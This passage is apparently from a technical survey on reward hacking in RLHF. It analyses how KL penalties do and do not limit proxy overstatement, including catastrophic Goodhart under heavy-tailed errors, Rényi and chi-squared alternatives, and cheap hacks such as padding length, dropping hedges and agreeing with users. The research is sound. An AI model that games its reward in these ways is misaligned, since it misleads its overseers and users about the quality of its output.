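If the proxy and the true reward have a positive covariance under the reference policy, the true reward has a positive slope at λ = 0. Some finite β then gives a higher true reward than the reference policy, however bad the hacks are. This supports using a KL penalty, since the condition on the proxy is weak. In the example, the response with the highest proxy reward has the lowest true reward, yet a small step away from the reference policy still increases the expected true reward.

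But the correlation doesn't determine how far β can safely be lowered. Under Gaussian noise, the true reward rises without limit as β falls, even when the correlation is 0.1. In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.44, but the true reward stops improving after 0.034 nats.

The covariance also has to be positive on average within prompts, because tilting moves probability only between responses to the same prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by its correlation over everything the reference policy does, which in RLHF pools all prompts. Consider two equally common prompts with two equally likely responses each. On the first prompt, the true rewards are 0 and 1 and the proxy rewards are 1 and 0. On the second, the true rewards are 10 and 11 and the proxy rewards are 11 and 10. The pooled correlation is 0.98 because both rewards are much higher on the second prompt. Yet on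 each prompt the worse response gets the higher proxy reward, so training on the proxy lowers the true reward at every finite β. With a single β for all prompts, the slope of the true reward at λ = 0 is the average of the within-prompt covariances, so that average has to be positive for the true reward to rise at first.

### The highest-scoring response gains at every β

The tilted policy multiplies the reference probability of each response y by e^{λr(y)}/Z, where Z is the reference average of e^{λr}. For the highest-scoring response, the numerator is larger than this average unless all responses score the same. So if the highest-scoring response is a hack, training makes it more common at every finite β, though by less when β is larger.

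Hacks with lower scores can eventually lose probability, but only once the policy's average score exceeds theirs. Even then, they become more likely relative to every response that scores below them. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, traces reward hacking to this effect. If the reference policy produces two images equally often, the tilted policy favours the one with the higher proxy score, even if it is the worse image.

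In the three-response example, C is 3.3 times as common at the best KL weight as under the reference policy. The true reward is still higher than under the reference policy because B also becomes more common, rising from 20% to 27%, and the gain from B outweighs the loss from the extra hacks.

### Errors that cancel at one weight

The overstatement can be zero at a finite β by accident. Suppose B's true reward is 3 instead of 1, so the proxy understates B by 2 and still overstates C by 5. As β falls, both become more common, and their errors offset each other. At β ≈ 1.66, the proxy and true rewards have each risen by 0.22, so the overstatement is exactly zero. But C is five times as common as under the reference policy, and the errors cancel only at that weight. At β = 2 the proxy understates the gain by 0.02, and at β = 1 it overstates the gain by 0.30.

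There is a limit to how often such accidents can happen. The overstatement is zero when

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\big(\bar\varepsilon(s)-\bar\varepsilon\big)\,e^{\lambda s} = 0,$$

where p(s) is the reference probability of score s, ε̄(s) is the average error at that score, and ε̄ is the average error overall. A sum of n different exponentials has at most n − 1 real zeros unless all its coefficients vanish. One of the zeros is always λ = 0, the reference policy itself, so with three different scores at most one finite β can give zero overstatement. The only other possibility is that all the coefficients vanish, which means that the average error is the same at every score. That is calibration up to a constant, and it removes the overstatement at every β because of how the proxy was built.

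The overstatement can still grow under the weaker condition that the errors are uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. This condition makes both the slope at λ = 0 and the fixed ratio above zero, but the slope formula uses the covariance under the current policy, which stops being zero as C becomes more common. For example, if B's true reward is 1.9, the condition holds almost exactly, because the proxy's underestimate of B offsets its overestimate of C. The overstatement at β = 1 is still 0.47.

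The shortfall can't cancel out, even by accident. The inequality that Aouad and colleagues use to bound the true gain becomes an equality only for a policy tilted by the true reward itself. A policy tilted by the proxy can match that policy only if λr equals tu plus a constant for some t > 0. The proxy would then be a rescaled copy of the true reward, which premise 3 excludes. With a finite set of responses, the only other way to reach the maximum is to give only the truly best responses, and no tilted policy does that at a finite β.

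### Training that stops short of the tilted policy

Premise 1 describes a perfect optimiser. Any other policy falls short of the best value of the penalised objective by β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy, by the identity for J(π) given earlier. So when a model can represent only some policies, the best of them is the one with the smallest such divergence, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. A run that nearly maximises the objective ends near the tilted policy, but how near it needs to be depends on how small the true gain is.

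In the three-response example at β = 2.29, the objective is 0.23 at the reference policy and 0.293 at the optimum. A run that ends 0.01 short of the optimum has achieved 84% of the available improvement and lies 0.0044 nats from the tilted policy. Some policies at that distance have a true reward of only 0.15, below the reference policy's 0.18. So a weight that is harmless in theory can do harm if a small training error happens to favour C. The error could just as well favour B, and β controls neither outcome. Imperfect optimisation therefore makes the size of the gap less predictable and gives no reason to expect it to vanish.

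Deliberately stopping training early can have the same effect as choosing a larger β. Suppose there is no penalty, and each update multiplies the probability of every response by e^{ηr} and then renormalises. After n updates the policy is the tilted policy with λ = nη, so fewer updates correspond to a larger β. This fits what Gao and colleagues observed, that the penalty acted much like early stopping on the gold score. Real updates change parameters that many responses share, so they may not produce exactly these tilted policies.

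### Finding the best β

When the true reward peaks at a finite β, its covariance with the proxy is zero at that β. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) turns this condition into a tuning method for *soft best-of-n*, which samples n responses from the reference policy and picks one with probability proportional to e^{λr}. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, uses responses with both proxy and true scores to find the λ at which the covariance is zero. In a synthetic test, the proxy agreed with the true reward except on the top 5% of responses, where the two moved in opposite directions. Once n reached about 50, the tuned method gained about 10% in true reward over taking the response with the highest proxy score. When the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

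Khalaf and colleagues say HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs samples of the true reward. They suggest using a stronger but more expensive judge for a one-time calibration. The proxy score can't replace those samples. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the true reward may start to fall before the proxy stops improving, so deciding when to stop requires protected evidence about task quality. In the three-response example, the proxy reward at the best β has risen by only 5% of its possible improvement, so a developer watching the proxy would see nothing unusual at that point.

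Developers can at least do the search without training a new policy for each β. *Steered Not Stirred* gives an identity in which the true gain at any λ equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and the ratio π_λ/π_ref. Developers therefore only need to score responses from the reference policy and reweight them. Aouad and colleagues approximated tilted policies this way, with 8,192 sampled responses per prompt.

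Rare hacks may be missing from these samples, just as they may be missing from the reward model's training data. If someone labels 100 reference responses in the three-response example, there is a 37% chance that none of them is C. The proxy then looks perfect and the smallest possible β appears best, but using it would produce a policy that nearly always answers C.

Lowering β step by step until the measured true reward starts to fall carries another risk, because the true reward can later rise above its first peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger, but tilted policies provide a counterexample. Let four responses have reference probabilities in the proportions 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The true reward is about 0.83 at β = 0.145, falls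 to 0.17 at β = 0.087, and then climbs towards 1. A true reward that is rising may also fall again at a smaller β.

### The best weight still leaves a gap

The three-response example reaches its highest true reward at β = 2.29, but C's score is still wrong by 5. The overstatement is 0.113, about four times the true gain of 0.027. Optimizing a perfect reward could have raised the true reward to 0.299 within the same KL divergence of 0.034 nats, so the shortfall is 0.092. Of these measures, only net harm is zero, and it would also be zero at β = 2 or β = 10.

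The same would happen with other numbers. At the best KL weight, the true reward is at its peak, so its slope is zero while the proxy reward is still rising. The next small increase in proxy reward is therefore all overstatement. If the overstatement happened to be zero at that weight, it would be nonzero on either side.

So a β can be optimal for a given proxy without removing the gap. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that reducing optimisation pressure does not fix an unreliable reward signal. The optimum at 2.29 exists only because C's score is wrong. Correcting that score from 3 to −2 would remove the peak, and the true reward would then keep rising towards 1 as β fell.

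## What a limit on divergence guarantees, and when the guarantee fails

The calculations so far needed the true reward of every response. Developers don't have that, but they can measure the KL divergence and the proxy reward during training. A more useful result would therefore limit the overstatement for every policy within a given KL budget. Such limits exist, but they depend on how rare large errors are under the reference policy. For some kinds of error, no positive KL budget limits the overstatement.

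### The worst case within a KL budget

The inequality that bounded the gain from a perfect reward holds for any quantity that depends on the response. Apply it to the proxy error, measured from its average ε̄ under the reference policy. For every t > 0,

$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varepsilon]-\bar\varepsilon\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t(\varepsilon-\bar\varepsilon)}\big].$$

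The left side is t times the overstatement. The last term depends only on the reference policy, and it is large when extreme errors are common. The error is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ if this term is at most σ²t²/2 for every t, which is its value for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K, the overstatement is then at most K/t + σ²t/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

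$$O(\pi) \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

For σ = 0.5 and K = 2 nats, the bound is 1.0. It is zero only if K = 0 or σ = 0, and if σ = 0 there was no gap to begin with. Because the bound is proportional to the square root of K, halving it requires cutting K to a quarter.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same bound for the gain in reward and stresses that it depends on the tails of the reward under the reference policy. A better training algorithm can't exceed this bound. The version for errors is equally general, since it doesn't assume that training reached the tilted policy or that the errors are independent of the true reward.

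In the Gaussian example, σ was 0.5 and the overstatement at 2 nats was 0.45, less than half the bound. Only 0.4 of the 2 nats came from raising the noise, which gives 0.5 × √(2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.45. A policy whose 2 nats all came from raising the noise would reach the bound exactly.

Subtracting the bound from the proxy gain gives a minimum for the true gain. In the Gaussian example, the proxy gain of 2.24 guarantees a true gain of at least 1.24, and the actual gain is 1.79. So if a developer knows σ, a proxy gain above σ√(2K) guarantees that the true gain is positive. The same calculation works with the average KL over many prompts, as long as one σ is valid for every prompt.

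A fixed β gives a similar bound, although it doesn't set K directly. If a policy does at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, its β·KL is at most its proxy gain. If the proxy reward is also sub-Gaussian with scale σ_r, that gain is at most σ_r√(2·KL), so KL ≤ 2σ_r²/β² and the overstatement is at most 2σσ_r/β. Doubling β halves this bound, but no finite β makes it zero.

### Why σ is hard to estimate

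Using the standard deviation of the error for σ works when the error is normally distributed, but it can badly understate the risk from a rare hack.

In the three-response example, the error is 5 on C, which has a reference probability of 1%, and 0 elsewhere. The standard deviation of the error is 0.50, but the smallest valid σ is about 1.63, more than three times as large. At β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.32 nats and the actual overstatement is 0.60. Using the standard deviation as σ gives a bound of 0.40, which is too low, while the smallest valid σ gives a bound of 1.30.

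If the error always lies within a known range, half the width of that range is a valid σ. This doesn't require knowing how likely each error is, but the resulting bound can be too weak to use. With errors between −5 and 5, the bound is 10 for a budget of 2 nats, which is the whole width of the range, and 1 for a budget of 0.02 nats.

Most reward models don't have such a range. Mroueh notes that they typically end in a linear layer, so their architecture doesn't bound the output.

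Errors can also have tails that are heavier than normal but still fall off exponentially. Mroueh describes an intermediate class, called *sub-gamma*, with a second parameter c for how slowly the tail falls. The standard bound for this class is

$$O(\pi) \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K} + cK.$$

With σ = 0.5, c = 0.5 and K = 2, the limit doubles from 1.0 to 2.0, but it still goes to zero as the budget shrinks to zero.

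### Heavy-tailed errors and catastrophic Goodhart

The bound disappears when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, e^{tx} times the probability of exceeding x goes to infinity as x does. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has such a tail and a finite average under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

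Their construction is simple. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. Keep the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average score then rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of responses now scores more than t. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{score}>t)}.$$

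When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. The divergence levels off if the tail is exponential, because the logarithm then grows in proportion to t.

The table shows this for c = 10. The power-law score exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x above 1, and the exponential score exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ. In every row, the average rises by about 15 for the power law and 10 for the exponential.

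| Threshold t | Policy's probability above t | KL, power law (nats) | KL, exponential (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

Raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats with the exponential tail, but an arbitrarily small divergence is enough with the power law.

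Suppose the heavy tail comes from the error and the true reward is sub-Gaussian with scale 1. In the last row, the true reward can rise by at most √(2 × 0.0003), or about 0.024, while the proxy reward rises by 15. In the limit, the policy's true reward is no higher than the reference policy's, however high its proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

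Raising β doesn't help. If a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward for almost no KL, the penalised objective has no maximum at any finite β. The constant Z in the formula for the tilted policy is infinite, so there is no tilted policy to study. (An exponential tail is a borderline case. For the exponential in the table, the objective has a maximum when β is above 1 and none otherwise.)

The proof for scores also applies to language models because a model builds its response by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of complete responses therefore corresponds to some choice of token probabilities. The policy in the last row would match the reference on 99,999 responses out of 100,000. Someone reading a sample of its output would probably see nothing wrong, although its logged proxy scores would include an enormous outlier.

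### Light-tailed, independent errors

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues also prove that the tilted policy's average true reward goes to infinity as β goes to zero if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

The tilting formula shows why independence matters so much. The factor e^{(u+ε)/β} splits into e^{u/β} and e^{ε/β}. If u and ε are independent under the reference policy, they stay independent under the tilted policy, and the distribution of u is exactly what a perfect reward would have produced at the same β. The error costs extra KL divergence but no true reward at that weight. As β falls, the average of u climbs towards its upper limit, if it has one. (For the argument to work at every β, both tails must be lighter than every exponential, so that Z stays finite.)

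Even this favourable case doesn't remove the overstatement, which grows without limit alongside the true reward in the Gaussian example.

The contrast between light and heavy tails also appears without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues study discarding every response whose proxy score is below a threshold, assuming the error is independent of the true reward. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting value if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if it is sufficiently light-tailed.

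They tested the pattern on synthetic data with best-of-n sampling, which selects the response with the highest proxy score from n draws, for n up to 65,536. The true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, except with one error distribution whose variance is infinite. With normal errors, the true reward of the selected response kept rising with n. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then fell, and in five of six cases the peak came at around n = 100 to 1,000. Mroueh proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n−1)/n, so the divergence at those peaks was no more than about 3.6 to 5.9 nats. With the infinite-variance error, selection barely improved the true reward at any n.

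### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail. They gave more weight to the results on Llama's text, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens, and concluded that the rewards are consistent with light tails.

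That is decent evidence about the bulk of the distribution, but a sample of 30,000 provides little evidence about responses rarer than one in 30,000. In the power-law table, scores above 1,000 have a reference probability of one in a billion, yet a policy can produce them 1% of the time with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the reference. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that light-tailed rewards don't guarantee light-tailed errors, though they consider exceptions unlikely.

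They also searched directly for token strings that Starling scores highly, using a gradient-guided method designed for finding jailbreaks. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average score would be only 0.019 higher. (The paper prints a gain of 0.0257, which comes from adding the 0.33 instead of subtracting it.) A large divergence would therefore produce a very small gain in score, which is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart.

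However, the search optimised the score, not the string's probability. The string had 133 tokens, so its log-probability averages about −10 nats per token, close to that of tokens picked at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. The result shows that this kind of gibberish is a poor way to exploit Starling under a KL penalty. A fluent response with an inflated score would incur a much smaller penalty, but the search wasn't designed to find one.

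Kwa and colleagues then deliberately built a heavy-tailed reward. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO, treating a reward model's score as the true reward and adding an error that depended on how often the response contained the word "the". A controller adjusted β towards a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that somewhat overused "the". Later, its responses were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The run shows that the controller does not necessarily prevent this failure, but it does not measure how common such rewards are. The researchers also point out that clipping the reward would have prevented the failure.

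### How much the heavy-tail theorem matters

Real rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because a model with a limited context length has finitely many possible responses and its reward therefore has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues accept this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to sufficiently large values. The table supports this looser definition, since a policy could still raise the average power-law score by about 10 with 0.02 nats of divergence if the score were capped at 10,000. A finite maximum restores a bound in principle, but the bound is useless if the maximum is huge.

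Developers can impose a lower maximum by clipping the reward. This is often sensible, but it adds a new error when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its reward is clipped at some limit, the agent has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond that limit.

The positive result's assumption of independence is harder to defend. Errors usually come from features of the response, such as length or tone, that also affect its quality. Kwa and colleagues show that the result can fail without independence, even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. In their example, the true reward is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

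Yet selecting for a high proxy score no longer produces high true reward. A very high score is far more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre response than from an outstanding response. As selection gets stronger, the average true reward approaches 1, the top of the interval in which errors occur, whereas selecting with a perfect reward would raise it without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0 instead of 1, but within the interval, better responses still need a smaller error to reach the threshold.

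Light-tailed, independent errors can't produce the eventual fall in Gao and colleagues' gold score. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is dependence, meaning that the features that inflate the proxy score also make responses worse. Alternatively, they say, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or better search methods may yet find heavy tails in the open ones.

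The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist, and training might never find them. PPO learns from responses that the current policy samples, so if the reference policy produces a hack once in 10¹⁸ responses, training will almost certainly never see it. The run with "the" went wrong because ordinary text already contains the word and each extra use raised the score, so the policy could learn the hack gradually. The theorem is much less worrying when the hack is an isolated string that the policy can't reach gradually.

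Kwa and colleagues doubt that training with a fixed β would usually drive the KL divergence to zero. They think the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL target. Once the average proxy reward is very high, a policy can raise it further by making its hacks more extreme, and it can free up KL for this by making its other responses worse. In that case, they expect the true reward to end up near its starting value.

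The theorem gives stronger reason to doubt that a KL limit guarantees a small proxy gap than to predict that training will fail. If a developer cannot rule out heavy-tailed errors, a small KL divergence does not prove that the overstatement is small. When training with a KL penalty works anyway, something besides the penalty must be part of the reason, such as light-tailed errors or the limits of the optimiser.

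### Rényi penalties

One response is to penalise a different divergence. The *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1, is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and never decreases as α rises. Higher orders put more weight on responses whose probability has grown by a large factor. As α goes to infinity, the divergence depends only on the largest such factor.

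Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a Rényi budget limits the gain in proxy reward for some heavy tails that defeat a KL budget. They assume that the probability of a score beyond x falls at least as fast as e^{−(x/k)^θ}, up to a constant factor, for some scale k. The tail is like a normal distribution's at θ = 2, exponential at θ = 1, and heavy below 1. Their bound on the proxy gain is

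$$C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\,[D_\alpha + C_{\alpha,\theta}]^{1/\theta} + 2\Big),$$

where C measures the scale of the scores and C_{α,θ} is a constant that depends on α and θ.

This bound rules out infinite proxy rewards at a finite budget, but it is a weaker guarantee than σ√(2K). At zero divergence the true and proxy gains are both zero, while the bound is still above 2C, so it doesn't imply that the gap shrinks as the policy approaches the reference. It also limits the proxy reward rather than the error, so the true reward can still be low. Power laws like the one in the table don't satisfy the assumption for any θ.

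The improvement comes from the form of the best policy, which gives a few extreme scores less influence. Unless the budget is large enough to allow only top-scoring responses, the best policy under a Rényi budget multiplies each reference probability by (r − t)^{1/(α−1)}, where r is the proxy reward and t is a threshold that depends on the budget. Responses that score below t get zero probability. With α = 2, t = −1 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the multipliers before normalisation are 1, 2 and 4. Exponential tilting with β = 0.5 multiplies the same responses by 1, 7.4 and 403, because an exponential grows far faster than a power of the score.

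Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model, with a stronger reward model as the gold judge. They made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking. With the KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, while with Rényi divergences of orders from 2 to 10 it mostly rose and levelled off.

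The second experiment used the reward model's unmodified scores and a policy that attacked the model through its raw token inputs, which can produce very high scores for nonsense. The results were similar. With KL, the target score kept rising while a separate reward model's score eventually fell. With orders 2 and 4, both scores tended to rise and then stabilise.

These results fit the theory but don't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength. All the main runs used a coefficient of 1, and a higher-order Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the same coefficient gives a stronger penalty. The power transformation also turns a score of 3 into 6,561 at the 8th power, so a KL weight of 1 reward unit per nat is tiny on that scale. Runs that also varied the KL weight would show whether a larger weight could have prevented the collapse.

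### A lower bound on the true gain

The case α = 2 leads to a simpler guarantee. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]-1.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the overstatement is at most the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy times √χ². The standard deviation is the right quantity here, although it was misleading in the KL bound. This bound holds for any error distribution with finite variance, including the power law in the table. For the three-response example at β = 1, χ² is 1.68 and the bound is 0.64, just above the actual overstatement of 0.60.

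Laidlaw and colleagues use the same inequality to bound the true gain from below. Write ρ for the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. Let g be the proxy gain divided by the proxy's standard deviation, and G the true gain divided by the true reward's standard deviation. For any policy that produces only responses the reference policy can also produce, their theorem gives

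$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy minus ρ times the true reward then has variance 1 − ρ², so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average can rise by at most √((1−ρ²)χ²). This rise equals g − ρG, and rearranging the bound gives the theorem.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 0.5 and the proxy reward has risen by 0.7 standard deviations. The square-root term in the bound is √(0.36 × 0.5) = 0.424, so the guaranteed true gain is (0.7 − 0.424)/0.8, or about 0.345 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their bound cannot exceed (1 − √(1−ρ²))/ρ times √χ², which is 0.354 here, so this policy's guarantee is close to the largest possible at that divergence.

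The same quantities give a stronger guarantee if we split the true reward into a part proportional to the proxy and an uncorrelated remainder. The first part contributes ρg to the gain in true reward, and the remainder can reduce that gain by at most √((1−ρ²)(χ²−g²)). In the example, this guarantees a gain of 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.50 standard deviations. Like the original guarantee, this one is positive exactly when g exceeds √((1−ρ²)χ²).

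Whenever that condition holds, the policy's true reward is no lower than the reference policy's. The theorem therefore also suggests a training objective, the proxy reward minus σ_r√(1−ρ²) times √χ², where σ_r is now the proxy's standard deviation. The reference policy's gain on this objective is zero, so the policy that maximises it can't have a lower true reward than the reference. A proxy that correlates better with the true reward needs a smaller coefficient. The theorem gives this coefficient directly, whereas the usual KL weight is found by searching over training runs.

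### What the theorem leaves open

A policy guaranteed to do no net harm can still fall short of what a perfect reward would achieve. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.5, optimizing a perfect reward could raise the true reward by up to 0.71 standard deviations, about twice the 0.345 that the theorem guarantees. Laidlaw and colleagues guarantee near-optimal performance only when the reference policy is already near-optimal.

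The guaranteed gain may also be zero for every policy. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Their cases involve several starting situations (in RLHF, the prompts) whose frequencies the policy can't change.

The earlier example with two prompts shows that a high pooled correlation, there 0.98, does not guarantee an improvement in true reward. Always choosing the response with the higher proxy reward gives a chi-squared divergence of 1 but a proxy gain of only 0.10 standard deviations, because most of the proxy's variation is between prompts. Subtracting the square-root term of 0.20 gives a lower bound of about −0.10 standard deviations, and the true reward does fall by about that much. But for a single prompt with a positive correlation, the theorem always guarantees a gain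 in true reward for a small enough step towards higher proxy rewards.

Developers also have to estimate the correlation from labels on the reference policy's responses, and a small sample can miss a rare hack. In the three-response example, a sample without C gives an estimated correlation of 1 instead of 0.44. The penalty in the theorem is then zero, so every gain in proxy reward appears to be a gain in true reward.

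With the right correlation, the theorem guarantees a true gain of 0.022 in that example at the best weight, β = 2.29, and the actual gain is 0.027. At β = 1, the bound is negative and the true reward falls.

### Why chi-squared punishes rare responses more

Over the trained policy's responses, KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, and chi-squared divergence averages π/π_ref minus 1. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the KL penalty on a response grows linearly with the log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

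If training raises a response's probability from one in a billion under the reference policy to 1%, the response adds 0.01 × log(10⁷) = 0.16 nats to the KL divergence but 0.01 × 10⁷ = 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence. In the power-law table, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 down the rows while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10⁴ to 10⁸, so chi-squared most heavily penalises the policies that look safest by KL.

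A limit on KL divergence lets a policy give a rare response far more often than a comparable limit on chi-squared divergence does. For small changes spread over many responses, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so limits of 0.25 nats and 0.5 respectively allow similar changes. But if the reference policy gives a response one time in a billion, the KL limit allows the new policy to give it about 1.6% of the time, while the chi-squared limit allows at most 0.0022%.

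Because the guarantee is so strict, it covers only small changes. The chi-squared divergence is always at least e^{KL} − 1, so the targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks imply chi-squared divergences of at least 402 and 22,025. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 12 standard deviations at 6 nats, or 89 at 10 nats, before the theorem guaranteed any true gain.

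The theorem doesn't guarantee a gain even in the Gaussian example at 2 nats, where the chi-squared divergence is 53.6, although the KL bound with a known σ guaranteed a gain of 1.24. In that example, the theorem stops guaranteeing a gain at about 1.3 nats. A developer who wants to move the policy further needs to know something about the tails of the error, which a correlation doesn't provide.

Chi-squared hasn't replaced KL in practice. Lambert observes that many alternative regularisers appear in one line of research and disappear in its next model iteration, often because they stabilised an experiment that researchers could later simplify. Chi-squared is also hard to estimate from samples, since a few responses with huge probability ratios can account for nearly all of its value, and samples are most likely to miss those responses.

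## Hacks that need only a small KL divergence

A policy can exploit a proxy within a KL budget through common flaws as well as through rare responses with extreme scores. If the reference policy already produces some kind of flawed response fairly often, training can make it the usual response with a KL divergence of about one nat. This can happen without heavy tails, even when the reward model makes only small mistakes.

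### The price of a behaviour in nats

Suppose a fraction p of the reference policy's responses to a prompt show some behaviour, and training raises that fraction to q. The KL divergence is then at least

$$d(q\,\|\,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

A policy reaches this minimum if it leaves relative probabilities unchanged among the responses that show the behaviour and among those that don't. Changing them within either group adds to the divergence.

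| Rate under the reference policy | Rate after training | Minimum KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 0.19 |
| 30% | 100% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 100% | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 5% | 0.49 |
| One in a million | 100% | 13.8 |

A KL divergence of 6 nats, one of the targets that Ziegler and colleagues used, is enough for the trained policy to show a behaviour in every response if the reference policy shows it in at least 0.25% of responses. Raising a behaviour's frequency from one in a million to 5% takes only 0.49 nats, because KL is an average over the trained policy's responses and the probabilities of the other 95% hardly change.

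A fixed β limits behaviours differently from a fixed KL budget. If the proxy adds a bonus b to every response that shows a behaviour, and scores don't otherwise depend on it, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e^{b/β}. Raising its frequency from 30% to 60% takes a bonus of 1.25β. Raising it from one in a million to 5% takes 10.9β, although the KL divergence is less than half a nat larger. So a rare hack can fit within a small KL budget, but at a fixed β the proxy has to overrate it heavily before it becomes frequent, while a flaw that is already common needs only a slight bonus to become more so.

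KL divergence measures how unusual a change is for the reference policy, not how bad it is. The minimum KL divergence needed to change how often a behavior occurs depends only on the behavior's rates before and after the change, not on its reward. Raising the share of correct answers from 30% to 60% therefore requires at least 0.19 nats, and so does the same increase in flattering answers.

### Excess length and confident tone

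Length is a good example because a small change in a policy's probability of stopping can make its responses much longer. Suppose the reference policy stops after each sentence with probability 0.1, so its responses average 10 sentences. Halving that probability to 0.05 doubles the average length. If nothing else about the text changes, the KL divergence is only 0.33 nats per response.

The bias in the reward model can also be tiny. A bonus of 0.054β per sentence is enough to make the longer responses optimal. At β = 0.05, the value Lambert cites from open-instruct, that is 0.0027 reward units per sentence, or 0.027 for ten extra sentences. With rewards scaled to a variance of 1, few people would notice a bias of that size by reading scored responses. At about twice that bonus, 0.105β per sentence, no finite average length is optimal, because length has an exponential tail under the reference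 policy. Only a maximum response length would then stop the policy from writing more.

Changing how confident answers sound also takes only a small KL divergence. If the reference policy hedges in half of the answers where it should, reducing that share to 10% requires 0.37 nats. The change may involve only a few words per answer, such as leaving out "I think" or "probably".

A policy can combine such habits. If length, hedging and agreement with the user vary independently, doubling the average length, cutting hedging from 50% to 10% and raising agreement from 30% to 60% would add about 0.9 nats of KL divergence in total. The policy would seem quite different to its users, but 0.9 nats is far below the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for much shorter texts.

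### Agreement with the user

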